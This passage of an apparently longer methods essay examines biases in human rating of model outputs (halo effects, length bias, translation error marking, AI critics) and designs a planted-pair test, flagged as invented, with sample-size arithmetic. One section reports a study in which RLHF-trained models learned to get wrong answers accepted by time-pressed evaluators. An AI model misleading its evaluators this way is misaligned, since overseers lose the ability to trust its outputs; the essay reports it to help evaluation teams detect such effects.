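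An evaluator who cares about substance would welcome that change, but separating the ratings may not have caused all of it. People who rated naturalness on its own did not see the data, while those who rated quality or informativeness did. The correlations may therefore partly reflect who could check the text against the data. The reversal was also less clear with two other scoring methods, in which people scored texts relative to a reference. With those methods, overall quality already correlated with informativeness (0.48 and 0.55) when people rated everything together.

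Correlated scores can also reflect real links between criteria. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) found low to moderate correlations between most criteria in existing datasets. The highest, 0.76, was between how interesting and how enjoyable a dialogue was, two qualities that plausibly go together. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), outsiders who read other people's conversations with a recommender system gave closely related scores for satisfaction, trust and intention to buy, which either a halo effect or a real link could explain.

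Statistical corrections for real links between criteria can be unstable. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, estimated the halo of the same human raters at between 0.00 and 0.26 when the statistical model included only humans, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included AI judges. A halo figure from another study is therefore not a reliable benchmark for a team's own raters.

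### Lawyers with pairs and rubrics

Pairwise comparison avoids rating scales. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judging paintings agreed with each other more when they compared paintings in pairs than when they scored them one at a time, in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and criterion. But experts who share a bias will also agree, so a better test would use answers whose order of quality the experimenter set in advance.

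In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a test from 30 legal tasks, including analysing a court order and revising an indemnification clause. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate answers to each task. The levels differed in analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance.

The raters were 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. From one task to the next, each lawyer alternated between scoring three answers against a rubric (a list of specific points for which an answer gains or loses marks) and comparing three answers two at a time. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

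| Result | Pairwise choice | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single comparisons that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The first row exaggerates the difference between one lawyer's pairwise choice and one lawyer's rubric scores, because it pools everyone's judgements on a task before ranking the three levels. Each task had about 17 choices for each pair of levels. If every choice has a 66.9% chance of matching the intended order and the choices are independent, a majority of 17 will match it about 93% of the time.

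Pooling helped the rubrics less because they hardly distinguished the levels. On individual rubric items, answers from two different levels received the same mark about three-quarters of the time. The rubrics came from an existing collection of legal tasks, and lawyers had not written them to detect these differences. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that other rubrics might do better.

### When the better answer is also the longer one

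The excellent answers were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. In 99.3% of the human comparisons, the answer at the higher quality level was also the longer one, so a lawyer who preferred long answers would have looked like a good judge of quality.

The lawyers chose the longer answer only about two times in three, so they were not simply counting words. A bigger difference in length didn't clearly raise the higher level's win rate, which was 64% in the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences and 66% in the quarter with the largest, where the gap was at least 962 words.

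Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent answer in each pair stayed the same, but Claude had written a new version of the weaker answer. The new version was meant to be longer than the excellent answer by as much as the old one had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the old weaker answer had 1,200, the target was 2,800.

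The excellent answer's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length and the changes that came with it had made no difference, the share would have stayed at 70.3%. If they had accounted for the whole preference, it would have fallen to 29.7%, as far below 50% as it had been above. Comparing the actual fall with that larger one, about 66% of the original advantage above chance was associated with length (95% interval roughly 44% to 94%).

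This calculation assumes that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Like Arena's length coefficient, the figure also combines any bias towards length with the value of useful content. Claude wrote the new answers afresh instead of padding the old ones, so it may have used the extra space for relevant analysis. Completeness was one of the six qualities the experiment had varied, and a lawyer could reasonably prefer an answer that covered more.

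The result doesn't show whether pairwise choice or a rubric protects better against surface cues, because the returning lawyers made only pairwise choices and nobody scored the new answers with the rubrics. In the original data, rubric scores favoured the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, close to what chance would produce. Because length and intended quality were correlated, these scores don't show whether the rubrics ignored length or failed to measure quality.

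Rubrics could also reward length. Yang and colleagues examined 84 rubric items and found that most matched the six qualities, mainly completeness. A long answer is more likely to mention each required point, whether or not it explains the point well.

Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice chose the higher level in 55.7% of pairwise comparisons, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length, or may have disagreed with the experimenters about what makes an answer excellent.

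### Marking errors in translations

Some evaluators of machine translation require raters to show what their judgments are based on, which a simple choice between two answers doesn't do. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the rater highlights every error and labels its type and severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used a version in which a major error usually adds 5 points to the score and a minor one usually adds 1. A passage with one serious mistranslation and two awkward phrases scores 7, and a perfect passage scores 0.

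Accuracy, fluency and style are separate categories of error. A rater who dislikes a translation's style can therefore record that without lowering its accuracy score, which should reduce dumping.

Freitag and colleagues tested the method on translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual conference that ranks translation systems. Professional translators marked errors in human translations and in the output of the best machine systems. Other professionals and crowdworkers gave each translation only a score from 0 to 6. The table shows where each group ranked two of the human translations among about ten candidates.

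| Evaluation | Paraphrased human translation, English to German | Second human translation, Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Original WMT ratings | 10th | 9th |
| Crowdworkers, plain scores | 5th | 7th |
| Professionals, plain scores | 3rd | 2nd |
| Professionals, error marking | 3rd | 2nd |

Both human translations came last in the original WMT rankings, but professionals ranked them above every machine system. The linguists who wrote the paraphrased translation had changed the wording and sentence structure of an earlier one as much as they could. Freitag and colleagues concluded that crowdworkers prefer literal translations because those are easier to rate. If so, a close match to the source works as a surface cue, because a rater can notice it without judging whether the sentence is good German.

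But the last two rows of the table are identical. Professionals who gave plain scores ranked the human translations just as high as professionals who marked errors did, so expertise probably explains most of the reversal. The professionals' plain scores also had the advantage of three ratings per passage, while the crowdworkers gave only one.

Freitag and colleagues argued that error marking is still better at separating systems of similar quality, citing two Chinese-to-English systems that were only 0.04 points apart on the plain scale and further apart on the error scale. But the scales have different units. As a share of the distance between the best and worst machine systems, the gap was similar, at 29% on the plain scale and 35% on the error scale. Developers can, however, use error marks to see what to fix, which they can't do with a score from 0 to 6.

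Raters asked to mark errors may still miss them. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared marks by highly skilled professional translators with those from a WMT campaign. The skilled translators marked 90% of the errors that the WMT annotators had found, while the WMT annotators had marked only 21% of the errors that the skilled translators found. By that measure, the skilled translators marked roughly four times as many errors. Some of the extra marks may reflect stricter taste, but an unmarked passage is still weak evidence that a translation has no errors.

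### Several translations on one screen

WMT now uses a simpler form of marking for most of its evaluations. In Error Span Annotation, a rater highlights errors and labels each as minor or major, without naming its type, then scores the translation from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators used this method in the 2025 campaign for all but two language pairs, which they evaluated with MQM.

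WMT (2026) announced a contrastive evaluation for 2026, in which annotators see several translations of the same text together. *In the Blind* (2026) counted 561,481 marked errors in the resulting data, nearly half of them major. The annotators did not label errors by type, so analysts can't separate accuracy errors from style errors, as they can with MQM.

Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested the contrastive format on English-to-Japanese translations. Professional translators marked and scored one, two, three or four versions of a passage at a time. Three at a time worked best overall. The average time per passage fell by 31%, from 77.8 seconds to 53.7, and the average difference between two translators' scores fell from 20 points to 17.

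Some of the saved time may have come from less thorough checking. Translators marked an average of 1.9 errors per passage when they saw one version and 1.5 when they saw three, and every system's average score rose. The human translation also moved from fifth place to third. Comparison may have helped the translators appreciate it, but the test used only 97 passages and the scores were close.

Zouhar and colleagues found only a very small contrast effect from showing translations together, and very little effect from a translation's position on the screen. They did not deliberately vary a surface cue, so the experiment doesn't show whether comparing translations makes raters more or less likely to reward length or literal wording.

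In a smaller test with one translation on the screen, Zouhar and colleagues changed only the guidelines and the interface. They added a tutorial, a scale in steps of five points and a description of each score range. With these changes, translators marked 3.5 errors per passage instead of 2.8, and their scores were closer together, but they took about 11% longer. This result is more promising than the faster format for a team that wants raters to find more errors.

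### Sources and reference answers

Raters can mark only the errors they recognise, and they often need something to check against to recognise them. In *RankME*, the crowdworkers who judged informativeness could see the original data. On the six-point scale, their agreement was 0.93 when they rated all the criteria together and 0.78 when they rated them in separate tasks. For naturalness, which they had to judge by their own sense of the language, agreement was 0.07 and 0.12. Counting missing facts is easier than judging style, so access to the data doesn't explain the whole difference, but a source clearly gives raters a shared basis for their scores.

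A reference answer is quicker to use than a source. For the question about February 1900, a card with the answer "28 days" would let a rater reject the long, wrong answer at once. In translation, however, a reference can become a misleading cue. Freitag and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that raters who compare a translation with a reference may penalise correct translations that use different words.

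In the 2020 WMT campaign, crowdworkers evaluated Chinese-to-English translations by comparing each one with a human reference instead of the Chinese original. Their ranking correlated negatively with error marks made by professionals. The reference may have been partly responsible, but the crowdworkers also lacked the professionals' expertise, and no professionals worked from a reference alone.

For text, the danger of giving raters a reference answer should depend on how many good answers a question has. A question about a date or a calculation has one, so a reference is useful. Two good explanations of inflation may share little wording, and a rater given one as a reference might mark the other down for being shorter or in a different order. A list of the facts that any good answer needs is a plausible precaution because it gives raters no style to match, but JudgmentBench's poor results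 with rubrics are a reason to test such a list before relying on it.

### Time limits

A rater also needs time to use the sources. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers who were slower than the median chose the intended answer in 70.8% of pairwise comparisons, and faster ones in 64.9%. The lawyers were not assigned a pace, so the slower ones may have done better because they were more conscientious. The intended answer was also nearly always the longer one, so even this small difference is ambiguous.

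Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied people under time pressure in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve of. Participants had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a reading question or a programming problem was correct. The researchers knew the right answers.

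After the training, people accepted the models' answers more often, but the models did not solve more of the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programming problems. A developer who looked only at the approval rate would have thought the models had improved.

This is stronger evidence than a preference for bullet points, because people accepted answers that were known to be wrong. But everyone worked under a time limit, so the experiment doesn't show how many of those mistakes an extra half hour would have prevented. It also doesn't isolate a single surface cue, because the training could have changed the arguments themselves, for example by making a wrong answer more consistent or its code harder to check.

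### Critiques written by AI

If experts are too slow or expensive, an AI can search an answer for mistakes and give the rater a list. The list's usefulness depends on how many real errors the AI finds. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, two automatic systems found between 33% and 44% of the errors that highly skilled translators had marked. Newer systems do much better, and the best one in *Beyond Prompts* (2026) detected errors as well as human experts did, for about a twentieth of the cost.

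In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a language model at OpenAI to critique computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time, and the model caught more bugs than the paid reviewers did. But it also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a rater to reject correct code.

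Human reviewers working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, evidently because they filtered out some of its false alarms. Code suits this method because a reviewer can often run it to see whether a reported bug is real. A rater told that a legal memo overlooks an important precedent may have no quick way to check, and may trust the critique because it sounds confident.

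A team can measure how much critiques help and harm raters' judgment by recording each verdict before and after the rater sees the critique. Suppose raters judge 100 answers whose correctness the team already knows. If the critiques lead them to correct 12 wrong verdicts and abandon 5 right ones, the net gain is 7 correct verdicts. The 5 new errors are worth examining separately, because they may all come from one kind of question on which the critic is unreliable.

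## A worked test of whether a control reduces the pull of surface cues

Few of the controls described so far have been tested directly on people who rate model outputs. A team can test a control on its own raters with planted pairs, where the team already knows the better answer and has deliberately set the surface cues. The study below and its results are invented.

Suppose raters choose the more accurate of two answers. Each pair comes with a link to a reference source, but raters don't have to open it. The team wants to test a new rule. Before voting, a rater must highlight the sentence in the source that settles the question.

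### Aligned and opposed pairs

For each question, the team prepares a correct answer and a wrong one, each in a plain version and a polished version with headings, bullet points and a confident tone. The team then combines the four texts into two pairs.

| Pair | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 28 days, polished | 29 days, plain |
| Opposed | 28 days, plain | 29 days, polished |

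A rater who judged only by appearance would get every aligned pair right and every opposed pair wrong. Each rater judges 20 pairs of each kind, mixed in with ordinary work, and never sees the same question twice. The correct answer is on the left in half of the pairs.

The team randomly assigns raters to the usual procedure or the new rule, because raters who volunteered for extra checking would probably be more careful anyway. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of trials at medical journals, accepted studies that randomised either manuscripts or reviewers. Here the team has to randomise raters, not individual outputs, because a rater who gets used to checking sources may keep doing it when the rule no longer applies.

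### The weights on correctness and polish

The analysis uses log-odds, as the Bradley–Terry model does:

aligned pairs: logit P(choose the correct answer) = a + b

opposed pairs: logit P(choose the correct answer) = a − b

Here a is the weight on correctness and b is the weight on polish. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The average of the two logits is a, and half their difference is b.

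Under the usual procedure, raters choose correctly in 90% of aligned pairs and 60% of opposed pairs:

ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 and ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41

a = (2.20 + 0.41) / 2 = 1.30

b = (2.20 − 0.41) / 2 = 0.90

With the highlighting rule, the figures are 88% and 76%:

ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99 and ln(0.76/0.24) = 1.15

a = (1.99 + 1.15) / 2 = 1.57

b = (1.99 − 1.15) / 2 = 0.42

The weight on polish fell by more than half, and the weight on correctness rose a little. If both answers were equally polished, the term containing b would be zero, and the model predicts that raters would choose the correct answer 79% of the time under the usual procedure and 83% under the new rule.

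Average accuracy alone could mislead the team. A rule that made raters suspicious of polish might produce 76% accuracy on aligned pairs and 88% on opposed ones. The average would still be 82%, but b would be −0.42, a bias towards plain answers.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) uses the term discriminant validity for the question of whether annotations depend too much on something they are not meant to capture. The practitioners interviewed for it did not report checking this.

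### The same arithmetic on published results

Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in about 50 or 100 words and include several major factual errors in some answers, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. The first two rows below give the win rates implied by their ratings when length counts as the polish.

The last two rows come from automated judges. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on correct and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with markdown. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) used that test on a reward model before and after changing the weight of each preference pair in its training.

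| Judges | Aligned | Opposed | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (Wu and Aji) | 71% | 42% | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Experts (Wu and Aji) | 87% | 69% | 1.34 | 0.56 |
| Reward model, before (Wang and colleagues) | 87.6% | 42.4% | 0.82 | 1.13 |
| Reward model, after (Wang and colleagues) | 73.6% | 56.6% | 0.65 | 0.38 |

The experts and the crowdworkers gave length about the same weight, but the experts gave correctness nearly five times as much weight as the crowdworkers did. The experts seem to have done better because they noticed more errors, not because length influenced them less. Their figures are rough, since they made only 200 comparisons across twelve kinds of answer. The longer answers may have contained more useful advice, so b may not measure only bias here.

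The reward model's overall accuracy hardly changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%, while its weight on polish fell by two-thirds. Wang and colleagues also had results for pairs with matching styles, which allow a check on the formula. Before the change, a predicts 70% on those pairs, and the model scored 70.6%. Afterwards, a predicts 66%, but the model scored 69.1%, so the formula probably exaggerates the fall in a. The formula assumes that all pairs are equally hard, but these averages combine chat, code, maths and safety. A team using planted pairs should include some with equal polish so that it can check the formula too.

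### Why agreement would miss the change

Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each has a 60% chance of being right on an opposed pair and they judge independently, they agree 0.60² + 0.40² = 52% of the time. If that chance rises to 76%, they agree 64% of the time. In the invented study, agreement averaged over aligned and opposed pairs rises from 67% to 71%.

A team that looked only at agreement would see a small improvement but not its cause. Agreement would have risen by the same amount if the new rule had made polish more persuasive and cut accuracy on opposed pairs to 24%.

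Statistics that correct for chance agreement don't solve this problem. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) recommends them because the raw percentage can overstate reliability, but Cohen's kappa, one such statistic, would rise from 0.34 to 0.42 in both cases.

### How many raters the test needs

The team wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 76% on opposed pairs, at the usual 5% significance level. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give this formula for the number of independent judgements in each group:

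n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.76 × 0.24) / (0.76 − 0.60)² ≈ 130

A common variant, which pools the two groups when calculating the variance under no difference, gives 133.

Judgements by one person are not independent, because a rater who falls for polish once is likely to do so again. With 20 opposed pairs per rater and a within-rater correlation of 0.05, the team multiplies the sample by the design effect:

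1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

133 × 1.95 ≈ 259 judgements, or 13 raters per group

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Plan | Raters per group |
|---|---|
| Original plan | 13 |
| 40 opposed pairs per rater | 10 |
| Within-rater correlation of 0.10 | 20 |
| Rise from 60% to 70% | 35 |
| Detect the fall in b itself | 26 |

Doubling each rater's work reduces the number of raters needed by only three, so recruiting more people is usually a better use of money. The correlation of 0.05 is a guess, which a pilot can improve. Naqvi and colleagues warn against using a pilot to predict the size of the effect, because the estimate would be too unstable. They advise planning for the smallest difference that would matter.

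Accuracy on opposed pairs can rise because raters notice more errors, even if polish sways them as much as before. To show that b fell, the team has to compare two log-odds in each group, and the random errors in all four add up. With 13 raters per group, the fall of 0.48 would have a margin of error of about 0.47. About 26 raters per group, each judging 20 pairs of both kinds, would give the team an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

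Questions vary, as raters do. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), accuracy on 30 two-choice questions ranged from 19% to 88%. If everyone judges the same 40 questions, the result may not hold for other questions, so the team should draw each rater's questions from a larger pool. *FriendBench* (2026) recommends a statistical model with separate random effects for raters and items. Such models can require many more raters. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for each rater's behaviour across items raised the best number of raters for one dataset from 40 to 100. Thirteen is therefore a minimum, and such a simple calculation is also slightly optimistic for groups this small.

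### Certifying the right answer

Someone other than the raters has to confirm that the correct answer is correct and the wrong one is wrong. Liu and colleagues ran tests on computer code, compared maths answers with known solutions, and had people check the facts in chat answers. They discarded a chat question if either answer failed this check, and kept fewer than 200 of the 519 questions.

Models asked to plant errors don't always succeed. In *FLAWS* (2025), where models inserted errors into scientific papers, people judged 90% of one model's errors and 97% of another's to be real. Annotators for *PersEvalBench* (2026) found that 88 of 100 planted errors matched their descriptions, and the researchers rewrote the other 12. If one in ten of the answers meant to be wrong were actually right, even a perfect rater would have to guess on those pairs and would score only 95%.

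Raters also need a realistic chance of finding the error. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study in which a journal planted nine major errors in papers, and its reviewers found 2.6 on average. A team can first show the plain versions of both answers to a separate group, then drop the questions that nearly everyone gets right and those that people answer no better than chance.

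### Keeping the polish natural and the pairs hidden

The polished answers should look like ones that current models write, and the plain ones should look like ordinary short answers. Rewriting both versions, as in the double rewrites described earlier, helps spread accidental changes evenly. Maths questions are convenient because, as *One Bias After Another* (2026) points out, a writer can change an answer's length while keeping it correct. However, raters may check a calculation more readily than a medical claim.

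The team also needs to confirm that the polish is noticeable. To check tone, it could adapt the experiment in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, where participants compared two versions of a claim and said which expressed it more confidently, without knowing that a language model had written one of them. The team could ask the same question of people who won't take part in the main test.

If raters recognise the planted pairs, they may check those carefully and hurry through the rest. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that workers can flag test questions that are drawn repeatedly from a small pool.

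In *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, Naderi and Cutler (2025) invited 26 workers with suspicious records to compare videos, including test items with known answers. Fifteen passed these items when the researchers swapped or renamed the clips, but failed when the worse video had the larger file. They had evidently been using file size to pass the checks.

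With the old test items, which could be identified by file size, workers rated compressed videos that should have looked identical to the originals 1.9 points worse on a scale from −3 to 3. The difference was 0.09 points with items that could not be identified this way. For text, the team should check that planted answers load at the same speed as ordinary ones and are not labelled differently in the page's code. It can also ask raters at the end which pairs they thought were tests, much as a blinding index uses guesses about the source.

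Naderi and Cutler used one set of hidden items to reject careless work and another to measure the accuracy of what remained. A team evaluating text should likewise keep its planted pairs separate from any hidden anchors it uses to exclude raters. It should also analyse the data from everyone it assigned to each group. Otherwise, a demanding new rule might appear to work only because careless raters had dropped out of the group using it.

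### Testing one control at a time

If the team introduced the highlighting rule, a warning about style and a separate style scale all at once, it couldn't tell which had reduced b. It might keep paying for highlighting when the style scale had caused the reduction.

Highlighting takes time, and the extra minute might help more than the highlighting itself. To separate the two effects, a team could add a third group that follows the usual procedure but has to spend as long on each pair as the highlighting group does. Wu and Aji enforced a minimum time by making all their crowdworkers wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice.

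Once two controls have each worked alone, the team can test them together. The combined effect may be smaller than the sum of the separate effects, because both controls may prevent the same mistakes and the longer procedure may tire raters.

### A separate question about liking

The test measures judgements of correctness, so it can't show whether users enjoy polished answers. To find that out, the team needs to show ordinary users the plain and polished versions of the same correct answer and ask a question such as "Which of these answers would you rather receive?"

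These users should not also rate accuracy. *Hedonic response sensitivity to variations in the evaluation task* discusses how the wording of a question can make tasters more analytical, and *Investigation of bias of hedonic scores* concluded that asking people to describe a product may, but won't always, bias how much they say they like it. If 70 of 100 users prefer the polished version, the company has a good reason to keep the formatting in its product, even while it tries to stop formatting from influencing accuracy ratings.

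### What to report

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined human evaluations from a major language-processing conference and found that 34% omitted the number of ratings per item and 28% the number of workers. Drawing partly on *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) and the checklist in *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021), a team should report:

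- who the raters were, how the team assigned them, and how many finished in each group
- how many planted pairs each rater saw, how often they appeared, and any score that led to exclusion
- who certified the answers, how many pairs failed, and some complete examples
- the sample-size calculation, including the expected difference and the within-rater correlation
- the percentage correct on aligned, opposed and equally polished pairs in each group, with a, b and their margins of error
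- results for each type of question, since a control may help with dates and harm ratings of medical advice
- the time per pair, and how many planted pairs raters recognised
- the hedonic result, separately from the accuracy scores
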